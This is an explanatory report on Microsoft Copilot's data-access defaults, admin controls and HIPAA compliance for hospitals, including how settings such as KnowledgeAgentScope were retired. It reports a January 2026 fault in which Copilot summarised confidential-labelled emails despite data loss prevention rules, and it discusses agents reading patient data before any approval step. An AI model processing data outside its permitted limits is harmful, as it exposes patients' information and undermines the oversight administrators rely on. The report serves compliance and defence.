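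Requiring users to approve edits screens out many of them. During the preview of the legal tools, more than 1,800 people generated nearly 100,000 edits and rejected about three in ten. These lawyers had volunteered to test the product and were probably watching it closely, so a tired manager reviewing the fortieth edit of the day may accept more.

Microsoft also stores the prompts and Copilot's answers in Microsoft 365, where administrators can search and audit them. For accounting work in Excel, Microsoft has announced a fuller audit trail that records what Copilot changed and why. This trail is kept in the accountant's chat history. Each accountant chooses whether to start it, so a finance department that needs such a record for every reconciliation can't rely on it.

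### Web queries fall outside the business associate agreement

Without a licence, Agent Mode could not use work data, but it could use the web, and web searches can send information outside the hospital.

When Copilot determines that a web search would improve its answer, it sends Bing a query of a few words. Microsoft removes the user's and tenant's identities. It doesn't send whole documents, and it sends whole prompts only when they are very short. The query can still contain words from a document that is open in Word or that the user has referenced. Microsoft says that in Copilot Chat, the query may also contain words from an uploaded file.

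Microsoft's examples show that a short web query can reveal a lot. When a user asks who someone's manager is and what the public web says about them, Copilot finds the manager's name in the tenant's data and searches the web for it, even though the user never typed it. In another example, a user asks about a possible acquisition of a company called Fabrikam, and Copilot searches for Fabrikam's strategy and financials.

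A doctor with a referral letter open might ask Copilot for current guidance on a drug. The resulting query would probably name the drug without identifying anyone. If the doctor asked what newspapers had reported about the patient's accident, the query could well include the patient's name, and removing the doctor's identity would not protect the patient's privacy.

Microsoft states in a footnote to its page on enterprise data protection that the business associate agreement does not cover these queries and that HIPAA compliance does not apply to them. Its Data Protection Addendum and the EU Data Boundary do not apply to them either. Microsoft handles the queries as an independent data controller, not as the hospital's processor. A hospital that allows identifiable health information in a query is therefore sending that information to a service that has not accepted HIPAA's obligations for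 it.

In its case for web search, Microsoft also promises not to use the queries to improve Bing, build advertising profiles or train foundation models, and to treat them as the customer's confidential information. These promises make misuse less likely, but they don't provide the agreement that HIPAA requires.

Web search is on unless an administrator turns it off by policy or has turned off a broader group of optional online features. In the US government's community cloud, it is off by default. Private hospitals therefore get less protection by default than federal agencies in that cloud, even for work as sensitive as cancer care.

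Users may not know that Copilot has sent a query. Copilot Chat shows the exact queries below its answer for 24 hours, but Microsoft says that the Copilot pane in Word or PowerPoint does not. Administrators can find the queries later in the audit log, which helps them investigate a disclosure but not prevent it.

Some health organisations have turned off Copilot's web search. NEOMED's *Microsoft Copilot*, a help page from a medical university in Ohio, cites HIPAA, the risk of accidental disclosure and uncertainty about how third parties store information. Without web search, Copilot can't consult current material online. Microsoft's *Empowering HIPAA-Compliant AI in Healthcare* suggests copying chosen websites, such as those of the US public health agencies, into the tenant's own search index, which Copilot can consult without sending a query to Bing.

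If an organisation keeps web search on, people using Copilot Chat can still turn web content off for themselves, following a change announced in July 2026, according to Microsoft (2026). Administrators can also block sensitive prompts from reaching web search, but they have to create the rule themselves.

### Copilot Cowork and its changing default

Agent Mode works on the file the user has open. Copilot Cowork, another Microsoft agent, handles longer jobs across several applications and keeps running after the user closes the laptop. A practice manager could ask it to prepare a supplier review, and it would draw up a plan, search the relevant email and files, write the documents and propose the meetings.

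Microsoft opened Cowork to its Frontier preview on 30 March 2026. It was off in the EU because of the data boundary, but on by default for eligible tenants elsewhere, with no administrator action required. Even then, people could use it only if their organisation had joined Frontier and Claude was enabled, and each user needed a paid licence and had to install Cowork from a catalogue.

Cowork must ask before it takes actions such as these:

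- sending an email or a Teams message;
- scheduling, declining or rescheduling a meeting;
- editing or moving a file.

Searching and reading are not on the list of actions that require approval. That spring, Microsoft's *Release notes* (2026) also announced fewer prompts elsewhere in Copilot when an agent fetches data from an outside system without changing anything there. This makes sense if the danger is an unwanted action, since people who face too many prompts stop reading them. But it leaves a confidentiality risk, because an agent can use more patient data than a task needs before it reaches the first step that requires approval.

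Cowork's default changed when it became generally available on 16 June 2026. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork is now generally available* states that it is off until an administrator enables it. Customers pay for each task on top of the Copilot licence, in credits that cost one US cent each on the pay-as-you-go plan. Administrators can cap spending for the tenant, a group or one person. Organisations that had used the preview kept free access until the end of June, then lost it unless they had set up billing, according to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork generally available today* (2026). The Outlook change, by contrast, gave the agent a wider scope if administrators ignored the notice.

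Cost is the most likely reason Microsoft turned Cowork off by default. Microsoft listed the change under cost management, next to the spending caps. Cost also fits the other defaults, since Agent Mode is included in the licence and is on, and Cowork was on while its preview was free. Risk fits less well, because Cowork could already send emails and move files in March, when it was on by default. When Microsoft changed the default in June, Cowork had more compliance controls than in March, including audit logging and legal search.

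Caution may still have played some part. Frontier customers had volunteered for unfinished features, so a looser default was easier to justify for them. Even in the preview, Cowork could not use a web browser until an administrator enabled it. But a hospital should not take a default as Microsoft's judgement of how risky an agent is. In June, Microsoft still listed data loss prevention, an important safeguard, as "coming soon" for Cowork. Data loss prevention uses automatic rules to stop sensitive data from being used or sent in forbidden ways.

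Microsoft has since made Cowork more prominent. On 17 November, Spataro (2026) announced in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* that Chat and Cowork now share a starting page called Home. When a request looks complicated, Copilot may suggest moving it to Cowork, and the user decides. Microsoft is also testing a feature that reads signals in people's email, meetings and Teams chats and suggests jobs to hand over (Microsoft, 2026). In its round-up for December, ChangePilot lists features with usage-based billing, a group that includes Cowork, as due to "go visible".

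Cowork won't run without billing, even if staff can see it. Administrators also have a setting that controls whether people see such features. If the feature is visible, staff may be the ones to raise the subject. A consultant who sees a button for clearing paperwork will ask why it doesn't work, and the compliance officer will have to answer on the spot.

Microsoft is already trying out Autopilot, an agent that can watch Teams channels and follow up on emails without waiting for a request. It began reaching Frontier customers on 17 November. Spataro says it can check with its user before key actions, which is looser than Cowork's fixed list. Autopilot is easier to supervise in one respect, because it has its own identity and a named manager. Its actions appear in the logs under its own name, so an investigator could see whether Dr Patel or the software had opened the messages.

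### Five weeks of release notes

Microsoft's release notes for 13 October to 17 November 2026, as Releasebot reproduces them, contain 23 separate changes to Copilot and the applications around it, once a duplicate is removed. If that pace continued, there would be roughly 240 changes a year.

Eleven of the 23 alter access to data or let the software act.

| What changes | Number | Changes |
|---|---|---|
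| Which data Copilot or colleagues can reach | 6 | Connections to Tableau dashboards, HubSpot customer records and Canva designs; web links in Copilot Notebooks; filters for Confluence pages; sharing of custom staff details across the tenant |
| What the software can do | 5 | An agent that builds SharePoint lists; custom agents in Outlook; an agent step in automated workflows; AI workflows in Teams; Cowork in the Edge browser |

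A broader definition could add three to the total: voice profiles that Teams builds from meeting audio if the user agrees, notebooks on the iPhone that carry context from one session to the next, and a PowerPoint feature that copies the style of an attached presentation. The remaining nine include an extra column for sorting email and an account picker.

The Edge change deserves the closest look from hospitals. Cowork can now open websites and fill in forms in the user's own browser, including on sites where the user is already signed in. If a hospital has enabled Cowork and its patient records run in a browser, the agent may be able to reach them with a nurse's access. Passwords stay on the nurse's device, and the hospital's existing browser policies still apply, though the hospital may have written them with only human users in mind.

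The count also supports part of the vendors' case. At least four of the eleven new powers from those five weeks need an administrator to act before they take effect: the Tableau connection, the Confluence filters, the staff details and the Teams workflows. The Confluence filters can also reduce what Copilot reads. But it is hard to find the few changes that matter. The hour a month that Everywan recommends for reading notices would allow about five minutes for each of the eleven, and none for the other twelve.

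Release notes also omit some of the largest changes. The legal tools became generally available on 15 October, the finance plugins by 29 October and Home on 17 November. Microsoft announced all three in blog posts, and none of them appears in the release notes for those weeks.

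## Copilot in SharePoint and the administrator's controls

A hospital that spots a change in time still needs a setting that blocks it and keeps working. Many hospitals keep their shared files in SharePoint. In mid-June 2026, Microsoft was due to start turning on an agent there, Copilot in SharePoint, for everyone with a paid Copilot licence. Administrators could block it with the KnowledgeAgentScope setting. Microsoft later scheduled that setting to stop working after 1 November, so a hospital that had blocked the agent in June had to block it again with different tools.

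### One setting from September 2025 to November 2026

The agent began as Knowledge Agent, a preview that Microsoft (2025) opened on 18 September 2025 to customers who opted in. KnowledgeAgentScope controlled where it worked. Administrators changed the setting by typing a command in PowerShell, Microsoft's command-line tool, and it came to have four values:

- NoSites kept the agent off everywhere, and was the default.
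- IncludeSelectedSites allowed it only on sites the administrator listed.
- ExcludeSelectedSites allowed it everywhere except on listed sites.
- AllSites allowed it everywhere.

A list could hold no more than 100 sites. A hospital with patient files on 140 sites could not exclude them all, so it had to list the sites where it allowed the agent instead. Customers who stored data in several regions also had to run the command once for each region.

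While NoSites was the default, tenants got no agent unless an administrator enabled it. On 15 May 2026, Microsoft announced that it would turn the agent on by default, in notice MC1311968, *Copilot in SharePoint will start rolling out to all tenants* (2026). From mid-June, licensed users would see a Copilot button in the corner of SharePoint pages and libraries. Anyone with permission to edit a site could ask Copilot to reorganise its files, build pages, or create and update documents. Microsoft promised to respect existing opt-outs for tenants and sites.

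Administrators could not easily tell whether that promise covered them. A tenant whose administrator had deliberately chosen NoSites showed the same value as one whose administrator had never heard of the setting, and the notice did not explain how Microsoft would distinguish them. In Topedia Blog's *Microsoft enables Copilot in SharePoint by default on all SharePoint sites*, the systems engineer Tobias Asböck expected Microsoft to change NoSites to AllSites. He advised administrators to run the NoSites command if they had never set the value, and to check it again in mid-June in case the rollout went wrong. This was sensible advice, since the command takes a minute to run.

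Microsoft's documentation made matters worse by contradicting itself. *Get started with Copilot in SharePoint (preview)* stated that the agent was on by default for licensed users, but further down it still listed NoSites as the default value. An administrator who read only the lower part would have concluded that the agent was off.

Microsoft announced that Copilot in SharePoint would become generally available on 30 September. Asböck (2026) reported in *Retirement of the SharePoint Page Agent* that by early October Microsoft was retiring a separate agent for building SharePoint pages because Copilot in SharePoint now did the same job. Earlier refusals appear to have remained in effect through the summer, since Microsoft still promised in its September documentation to honour them until 1 November.

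| Date | Microsoft's change | Tenant that never touched the setting | Tenant that chose NoSites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 September 2025 | Opt-in preview | Off | Off |
| From mid-June 2026 | Opt-out preview | On for licensed users | Off |
| 30 September 2026 | General availability | On for licensed users | Off |
| After 1 November 2026 (scheduled) | KnowledgeAgentScope stops counting | On for licensed users | On for licensed users, unless another control blocks it |

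The last row would have surprised most administrators. Asböck (2026) found the November date in Microsoft's documentation on 27 September, five weeks ahead, and noted in *Microsoft plans to enable Copilot in SharePoint on all sites* that Microsoft was not yet actively telling customers about it. A compliance officer who had read every Message center notice by then could have missed it.

Asböck wrote before the date, and the documentation describes a plan, so neither confirms that Microsoft stopped honouring the setting in every tenant on time. An administrator can check by signing in with a licensed account, opening a site that was on the exclusion list and looking for the button.

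Microsoft has a fair defence. It warned in its June documentation that how the agent is enabled would change at general availability, and companies often drop a preview's controls when it ends. But in its May notice, Microsoft promised to honour opt-outs and gave no end date. It also kept customers' explicit choices when it changed the default for Claude, and a customer could reasonably have expected the same here.

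### What replaced it

Microsoft named two replacements, and neither does the same job. One is a panel of site AI settings, which Microsoft's *Update to agents in SharePoint* (2026) introduced in May. Site owners run it, and in a hospital a site owner may be a ward manager or a head of department who has never met the compliance officer. As Microsoft described the panel in June, an owner could choose which agent opens from the site's agent icon and hide the Copilot button from visitors, SharePoint's term for people who can only read a site. Staff who edit the site's files would still see the button. Unless Microsoft has since added to the panel, owners can't use it to turn the agent off.

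The other replacement, Restricted Content Discovery, is much stronger. When a SharePoint administrator turns it on for a site, the site's files stop appearing in organisation-wide search and in Copilot's answers. People who already have access can still open the files and search within the site.

Restricted Content Discovery used to have a large gap, because files a person had recently viewed, edited or shared could still appear in Copilot. A nurse who had opened a patient's care plan on Monday might have found it in a Copilot answer on Tuesday. Microsoft (2026) announced in notice MC1427972 that it would close this gap in late July and also remove the Copilot button and AI menus from restricted sites. This change was also automatic, and it gave customers more protection.

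For a hospital with a short list of sensitive sites, Restricted Content Discovery is arguably better than the old exclusion list. KnowledgeAgentScope only controlled where Copilot in SharePoint appeared, whereas Restricted Content Discovery also keeps those sites' files out of Copilot's answers elsewhere. Copilot licences include SharePoint management features (Microsoft, 2026), so a hospital that has Copilot should not have to buy the control separately.

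Restricting a site, however, also hides its contents from the hospital's main search, so a nurse who looks there for a discharge checklist stored on that site won't find it. Microsoft presents the control as a way to limit discovery while an organisation reviews its permissions, which suggests temporary use, but a hospital would want it permanently.

Nothing directly replaces NoSites. A hospital that wants to keep the agent off all its sites would have to either withhold Copilot licences or restrict every site, which would remove most results from its hospital-wide search.

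### What the other controls can and cannot stop

**Licences** are the broadest limit on Copilot, since most Microsoft 365 users don't have a paid one. Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026*, puts the number of paid licences at over 30 million, about 6.75% of Microsoft 365's users. But a licence alone does not let a hospital give a doctor Copilot for research papers and withhold it for patient files, and staff without a paid licence still have Copilot Chat.

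Asböck points out that Copilot in OneDrive, where staff keep their own work files, came with the licence and did not depend on the former Knowledge Agent. The hospital's SharePoint exclusion list would not have covered a patient's letter that a consultant saved to OneDrive.

**Agent settings** let an administrator make agents available to all users, some or none. In December 2025, Microsoft began a change that meant choosing "No users" would no longer block every agent. It had announced the change in notice MC1185442, *Decoupling admin controls for agents on/off from Researcher and Analyst* (2025). Researcher and Analyst, a data-analysis agent, would remain available to everyone with a Copilot licence. People without access to agents would no longer see these two in the side menu but could still open them through Copilot's tools.

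Microsoft said that the two agents were part of Copilot's core experience and that customers had asked for the change. An administrator could still block each one in a separate list, the agent inventory, but a hospital that had already turned off all agents had to block these two separately. Microsoft identified no compliance considerations in the notice, although some administrators had presumably turned agents off for compliance reasons.

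A control that Microsoft released in autumn 2025 lets administrators block a SharePoint agent, but only in Copilot Chat, according to Microsoft's *Manage SharePoint agents in Copilot Control System* (2025). The agent can presumably still answer questions in SharePoint itself. Since May 2026, administrators have also been able to write rules that automatically block risky agents and delete inactive ones. The roadmap entry, Microsoft's *Admins will be able to define rules to automate agent lifecycle management* (2025), does not define "risky".

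**AI provider settings** once blocked the SharePoint agent by accident. Earlier in the preview, when the product was called AI in SharePoint, it needed Anthropic's Claude. If a customer had joined the preview without enabling Anthropic, users saw a message that the organisation's AI provider settings made the agent unavailable, according to Microsoft's notice MC1242587. A hospital that had kept Claude off because of its business associate agreement therefore blocked the SharePoint agent too.

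In May, Microsoft announced that the agent would run on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Reasoning, when the opt-out preview began. From then on, the hospital's refusal of Claude would not have blocked the agent. Customers can't choose the agent's model, and Microsoft says it may change the model again, so an administrator can't rely on a provider setting to block a feature.

**Sensitivity labels and data loss prevention** work on the files themselves. In mid-2026 Microsoft extended a label setting in Word, Excel and PowerPoint that stops a file's contents from being sent to Microsoft's online features for analysis, according to Collab365's *Sensitivity label setting expands Copilot content blocking*. When a data loss prevention rule blocks Copilot, the message that appears can now link to the organisation's own guidance (Redmond, 2026, *DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages*). A doctor who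 is blocked can therefore find out why, and may be less tempted to paste the text into another AI tool.

A label helps only if somebody has applied it, and older files often have none. The software can also fail to enforce a label, as Copilot did when it summarised confidential emails.

**App removal policies** do less than their name suggests. In April 2026 Microsoft released a policy for uninstalling the Microsoft Copilot app from work computers, in notice MC1289507, Microsoft's *New IT admin policy* (2026). It works only if all of these conditions hold:

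- the Microsoft 365 Copilot app is also on the computer;
- the user did not install the Copilot app personally;
- nobody has opened it in the last 28 days.

The first condition means that the policy always leaves another Copilot app on the device. The last condition exempts the people who use the app most. Users can also reinstall the removed app. The conditions make sense for the purpose Microsoft describes, which is to leave one Copilot app on each device without disrupting anyone. But they make the policy a poor way to keep AI away from patients' files, which staff can open in a browser anyway.

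Six weeks after publishing the notice, Microsoft resumed installing the Microsoft 365 Copilot app automatically on Windows computers that have its desktop Office apps. Automatic installation was on by default outside the European Economic Area, and administrators could opt out, according to Collab365's *Microsoft resumes automatic Copilot app installs on Windows devices* (2026). An American hospital could have been removing one Copilot app in the same month Microsoft was installing the other.

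To make Copilot easier to manage, Microsoft added packages of recommended settings to the admin centre, with an assessment of how far the tenant follows them. Microsoft (2025) promised that nothing in the packages would take effect until an administrator applied it. The packages should help a small IT department that doesn't know where to begin, but a hospital that wants less AI than Microsoft recommends will still have to work out its own settings.

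### GitHub and Chrome: what an unset setting means

KnowledgeAgentScope caused trouble partly because the meaning of an untouched setting changed. The same thing happened at GitHub, a Microsoft-owned service where programmers store and build software. Banks and hospital groups that write their own software may use its coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, which has separate settings from Copilot in Microsoft 365.

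In November 2025, GitHub (2025) fixed a fault in how large customers passed policies down to the organisations within them. After the fix, a policy that the parent company left unconfigured would be "disabled" in those organisations until an administrator explicitly enabled or delegated it. A day earlier, however, GitHub (2025) had released a policy for controlling agent mode in programmers' editors and set it to "enabled", because agent mode had been on for all users before the control existed and GitHub wanted to avoid disrupting them.

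The general rule changed in 2026, starting with AI models. GitHub's *Default model enablement for Copilot Business and Enterprise* (2026) gave administrators four weeks' notice that, from 26 August, any model they had not configured would follow a new overall default, which was "enabled". On 24 September, GitHub announced the same change for features, effective 22 October. Digital Matters' *GitHub Copilot Default Enablement* (2026) quotes GitHub's documentation: "If you don’t take action, unconfigured features will be enabled on October 22."

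The change covered Copilot's automatic code review and MCP servers, connectors that let an AI system use outside tools and data. A bank that had never made a decision about those connectors was due to get them on 22 October.

GitHub still handles refusals better than Microsoft did in SharePoint. It keeps explicit choices, and preview features stay opt-in. Before the date, a banner showed administrators how many of their policies were unconfigured. Administrators can also set the overall default to "disabled", which keeps future features off until someone approves them, whereas KnowledgeAgentScope let customers refuse only one product.

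GitHub's documentation also excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and models that its data retention agreement doesn't cover, such as Claude Fable 5. GitHub still seems to apply this exclusion. When Claude Fable 5.2 arrived in November requiring data retention, GitHub (2026) left it off until an administrator turned on the model's policy. At both Microsoft and GitHub, models whose makers keep customers' data have so far remained opt-in.

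GitHub's approach has weak points too. Digital Matters notes that neither the announcement nor the documentation lists every feature the October change covered, so administrators had to rely on the banner. GitHub (2026) also announced in August that a single policy would cover its cloud agent, the chat on its website and the chat in its mobile app. A bank that wanted the chat but not the agent may no longer be able to enable only the chat.

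Administrators can set the default for AI features in Google's Chrome browser with one policy, GenAiDefaultSettings. They can allow the features and let Google use the data to improve its models, allow the features but not that use of the data, or block the features. The policy covers a list that Google maintains, including AI search of the browsing history, help with writing, and Gemini, Google's AI assistant. Features that Google adds to the list later should take the same default, so administrators can block some of them in advance.

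Chrome allows Gemini if nobody sets a policy for it, according to Google's *Gemini in Chrome*. With the user's permission, Gemini can use the contents of the page they are viewing, which might be a patient's file in SharePoint. No SharePoint setting controls what another company's browser does with that file. Google also has a feature that carries out tasks across web pages, but does not yet offer it to users whose employers manage their browsers.

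The refusal takes effect only if the administrator sets it in Google's own Admin console. Many hospitals manage their browsers with other companies' tools, and Google treats those browsers as if the policy were unset. Chrome's built-in AI features are allowed by default in browsers managed through Google, which doesn't use the data to improve its models. In browsers managed through another company's tool, the default lets Google use the data for that purpose. A hospital could therefore give up a privacy protection by choosing a different management tool, without having considered privacy.

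In a post on the Brave browser's forum, *Requesting ability to disable GenAI features that google is rolling out*, a user reports having blocked the features through a setting on the computer itself. After an update, the browser ignored the setting because it did not come from "a cloud source". This is a single complaint about a browser other than Chrome, but Brave is built on the same code and the complaint matches Google's documentation.

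Firefox has a similar arrangement. Mozilla's *AIControls* describes a default that applies to a list of AI features unless the administrator sets one of them separately. A hospital could turn off the sidebar chatbot and keep automatic image descriptions in PDFs, which help staff who use screen readers.

### A hospital that wants no AI on its patient-file sites

Suppose a hospital keeps patient files on 60 SharePoint sites. In June 2026 its administrator put all 60 on the exclusion list, which worked. The list was due to stop taking effect after 1 November, so the hospital has to build the same protection from other settings. It wants to keep Copilot for its finance and training departments.

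Administrators can sensibly start with the settings that cover a whole site, then protect files that leave it, and then deal with particular agents and browsers.

| Step | Setting | What it adds | Vendor change that would undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Restricted Content Discovery on all 60 sites | Removes the Copilot buttons and keeps the files out of Copilot's answers | Microsoft retires or narrows the control, as it did with KnowledgeAgentScope |
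| 2 | A sensitivity label that blocks content analysis | Protects a file in Word, Excel or PowerPoint after someone moves it to another site | Microsoft adds a feature that the label setting does not cover |
| 3 | A data loss prevention rule for Copilot | Stops Copilot from using files with that label | Microsoft releases an agent before the rule works with it, as with Cowork in June |
| 4 | Agents limited to finance and training, with Researcher and Analyst blocked separately | Keeps clinical staff from using agents that search widely | Microsoft moves another agent outside the main setting, as in December 2025 |
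| 5 | No paid Copilot licences for staff who work mainly with patient files | Keeps Copilot in SharePoint away from those staff | Microsoft gives the feature to unlicensed users, as it did with inbox search in Outlook |
| 6 | GenAiDefaultSettings on "do not allow", set in Google's Admin console | Keeps Gemini in Chrome from reading a patient's file on the screen | Google releases an AI feature that is not on the policy's list |

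Restricted Content Discovery comes first because an administrator can apply it to 60 sites long before anyone has labelled the thousands of files on them. Labels come next because a site setting doesn't follow a file that leaves the site. If a doctor downloads a referral letter and uploads it to Copilot Chat, only the label and the rule based on that label can still protect the letter.

The fourth step, blocking Researcher in the agent inventory, could also take it away from the finance department unless the administrator can limit the block to certain users. The hospital might leave Researcher available if it decides that the first three steps protect the files well enough.

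The sixth step covers only Chrome. Staff who use Microsoft's Edge browser need a separate policy, especially now that Cowork works there.

The hospital should leave the Claude setting, the site AI panel and the app removal policy off its checklist, because a compliance officer could tick all three and still have an agent working on patients' files.

The protection can also fail even if no vendor changes anything. If the cardiology department opens a 61st site and fills it with clinic letters, Restricted Content Discovery is off there until somebody turns it on. The hospital needs a rule that whoever creates a site for patient files requests the restriction at the same time.

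The hospital can test its settings with a made-up patient. The administrator puts a file about a fictional person with an unusual name on several of the 60 sites. Once a month, a colleague with a paid licence opens those sites and looks for the Copilot button. The colleague then asks Copilot Chat, and any agents still available to clinical staff, what they can find about that person. If the name comes back, one of the settings has stopped working or never covered that route. A dated note of each result would also help the hospital document the evaluations that HIPAA requires after operational changes.

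## The Copilot fault that summarised confidential emails

A control can fail even when the administrator has set it correctly and the vendor has not retired it. In January 2026, Microsoft's customers began reporting that Copilot Chat was summarising emails marked confidential, although their own rules forbade it. Microsoft tracked the fault as CW1226324 in its service health feed, which is separate from the Message center.

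### From label to rule to exclusion

To keep an email out of Copilot's answers this way, the sender must give it a sensitivity label such as Confidential, and an administrator must write a data loss prevention rule that forbids Copilot to process anything with that label. Microsoft says in its documentation that a labelled message can still appear among the sources listed with an answer, but Copilot should not read it or use its contents.

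Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test in which the rule worked. The writer sent a labelled email about an invented Project Bunny, then asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content.

Even when the rule works, it covers only emails sent since 1 January 2025, so Copilot could read labelled emails from 2024 all along. The rule also doesn't cover calendar invitations or scan files that users upload into a prompt.

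The email protection itself arrived through an automatic update. Microsoft (2025) announced in notice MC1088731 that existing Copilot rules, which until then had covered files, would extend to emails without any action by administrators. The preview began in June 2025, and the rollout was due to finish in September. Some hospitals therefore gained a safeguard they did not have to set up, which is a point in favour of automatic updates. During the preview, however, the email rule produced no alerts or audit records.

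Microsoft attributed the fault to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up messages from two Outlook folders, Sent Items and Drafts. Copilot used the emails' contents even though they still had their labels and the rule was still in place. Other folders appear to have been unaffected, but TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that sent messages presumably include the incoming emails quoted below them. A doctor's reply to a patient, for example, often includes the patient's own account of the symptoms.

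### How customers found out

The Stack, a technology news site, saw Microsoft's alerts to customers, which supply most of the dates below.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since 21 January |
|---|---|---|
| 21 January | Start date that Microsoft later gave for the fault | 0 |
| 3 February | First alert to customers; Microsoft finds the cause and begins deploying a fix | 13 |
| 10 February | Microsoft reports that the fix is still rolling out | 20 |
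| 18 February | BleepingComputer, a security news site, brings the fault to wide attention | 28 |
| 20 February | The fix has reached most affected environments | 30 |
| 24 February | Date by which Microsoft expected to have finished | 34 |

Microsoft was slow to notice the fault but began deploying the fix within three hours of logging it. Microsoft has not made clear whether 21 January was the day an update broke the rule or the day customers first complained. Office 365 IT Pros treats it as the date of the first complaints, which would mean the fault began earlier. In the same week, Copilot Chat in Outlook was starting to gain access to unlicensed users' whole inboxes, but nothing Microsoft has disclosed connects this to the fault.

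The first alert described Copilot as "improperly summarizing email messages", which an administrator could easily have read as a complaint about poor summaries. The writer at Office 365 IT Pros, who follows Microsoft 365 for a living, learned of the fault from a reader's comment, and only then found that it had affected their own tenant, where Microsoft had already fixed it.

According to TechInformed, Microsoft did not say in its public updates how many tenants the fault affected, how many emails Copilot processed or when the defect entered the code. Microsoft did not answer The Stack's questions about whether sensitive information had leaked within or beyond customers' organisations. On 18 February, the company said it was contacting "a subset" of affected users. Office 365 IT Pros called for a post-incident report, partly to establish whether the defect had always been there.

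Copilot had about 15 million paid licences at the time, but that number is a poor measure of the fault's scale. The fault bypassed rules restricting Copilot, so it only affected customers who had labelled their mail and set up such rules.

GMX reports that the National Health Service in England posted Microsoft's notice on a support dashboard for its staff. VentureBeat lists the NHS among the affected organisations and gives its internal incident number, INC46740412. The NHS said that no patient information had been exposed, according to UNB's *Microsoft admits Copilot error exposed some confidential emails*. That is consistent with Microsoft's account that Copilot showed the summaries to the people who had written the emails, but it does not establish whether Copilot processed labelled emails about patients.

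The number of NHS staff at risk was probably limited. The NHS's *M365 Copilot FAQs* explains that staff need a separate Copilot licence, which local administrators have to buy.

### Microsoft's reply, and what the label was for

Microsoft told ITPro that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren’t already authorized to see". It said the user had written the emails and stored them in Outlook's desktop version. It also said its access controls and data protection policies "remained intact", but accepted that Copilot was supposed to exclude protected content.

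The first part of this reply matters because a fault that showed one doctor's mail to another would have been far worse. Security experts told John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, that employees often have permission to see far more than anyone intended. By Microsoft's account, this common problem with Copilot did not arise here, because users had written the emails themselves and already knew about them.

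But the reply describes the user's permissions, which had not failed. According to Microsoft's documentation, the data loss prevention rule applies on top of those permissions, so it blocks only emails that the user was already allowed to see. The rule is meant for cases where permissions alone are not enough protection.

Customers have good reasons to want a rule that keeps labelled emails out of Copilot's summaries. Suppose a consultant asks Copilot to summarise the week's correspondence for a department meeting. The summary includes a line about a colleague's illness from a draft email labelled confidential, and the consultant, in a hurry, pastes it into the agenda. Only the consultant, not the whole department, was authorised to read the draft. The rule exists partly to prevent this, because people reading the agenda may have no sign that the line came from a confidential email.

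Microsoft's claim that the policies remained intact is true only in the sense that nobody had deleted or altered them, because Copilot did not follow them for the emails in those two folders.

### Whether a hospital had to tell patients

Breaking a label rule is not automatically a breach under HIPAA, because the definition of a breach doesn't mention labels. eCFR's *§ 164.402 Definitions* defines a breach as acquiring, accessing, using or disclosing protected health information in a way that the Privacy Rule does not permit and that compromises the information's security or privacy.

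A hospital could argue that the fault did not meet the first part of that test. Doctors are allowed to read emails about their own patients and to use software that the hospital provides under a business associate agreement. On this view, the fault violated the hospital's policy but not the law.

On the other side, Tim Freestone, an executive at the data security company Kiteworks, argued in Information Security Buzz in May 2026 that what matters is whether the business associate agreement authorised the AI's processing, regardless of what the user could see. A vendor may use patients' data only as its agreement permits, so if the agreement binds Microsoft to follow the customer's settings, Copilot went beyond it. The rule could also be evidence that the minimum necessary standard was not met, because the hospital had decided that Copilot did not need those emails.

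If the use was not permitted, the law presumes a breach. According to FindLaw, the hospital must then use a risk assessment to show a low probability that the information was compromised. The assessment must consider at least four things: how sensitive and identifiable the information was, who used or received it, whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it, and how far the hospital has reduced the risk. One exception covers staff who come across information unintentionally, in good faith and within the scope of their job, provided the information goes no further. It would probably apply to many doctors who received a summary of their own emails.

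The answer depends on facts that differ between hospitals.

| Fact to establish | Points away from notifying patients | Points towards notifying patients |
|---|---|---|
| What the labelled emails contained | Budgets, contracts, staff matters | Names with diagnoses or test results |
| Whether Copilot used them | No stored answer draws on them | An answer repeats or summarises them |
| Who read the answer | Only the person who wrote the email | Somebody with no right to the information |
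| Where the text went | It stayed in services that the business associate agreement covers | Copilot put a patient's name into a web search |
| What the agreement allows | Copilot may process the hospital's mail generally | Microsoft may process mail only as the hospital's settings allow |

For the second row, someone has to read Copilot's stored answers, starting with those given to staff who handle patients' records. The list of sources can't show whether the rule failed, because Copilot may list a labelled email as a source even when the rule is working.

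If Microsoft's account of who saw the summaries is correct, most hospitals probably did not have to notify anyone. But the law puts the burden of proof on the hospital, so a hospital that simply repeated that account would be taking a risk. Microsoft's reply covers the third row of the table and leaves the other four to the customer.

eCFR's *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information* requires a hospital to notify patients without unreasonable delay, and no later than 60 days after discovering a breach. A breach counts as discovered once the hospital knows of it, or would have known with reasonable diligence. Counting from Microsoft's alert on 3 February, the deadline was 4 April. A hospital that first read about the fault in the news on 18 February might have assumed it had until 19 April, but a regulator could have disagreed.

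HIPAA does not apply to the NHS, but the GDPR requires appropriate technical measures to protect personal data. Freestone suggests that an organisation whose only measure was a vendor's label would find that difficult to defend to regulators.

### One company for the assistant, the safeguard and the logs

Freestone mainly criticises Microsoft for supplying Copilot, its controls and the only way to check whether those controls worked. Freestone compares this to a vault whose lock, alarm and cameras all run through one circuit breaker. VentureBeat reports that no security tool flagged the fault.

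Microsoft records how its rules act on Copilot in alerts and in a tool called Activity Explorer, as it noted when it extended the rules to web searches in March 2026. But an alert normally appears only when a rule catches something. If Copilot skips the rule, there is probably no alert, and the administrator sees the same empty list as in a week when nobody asked about confidential mail.

Freestone recommends an independent layer that checks every request before an AI system can reach the data, with logs that the customer controls. Kiteworks sells data security, so it has an interest in this advice. Freestone does not explain how another company's product would intercept requests from Microsoft's assistant to its email service, since both run in Microsoft's cloud. A hospital could keep its most sensitive correspondence in a separate system, but staff would then have to search in two places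 and the hospital would have to trust a second vendor's code.

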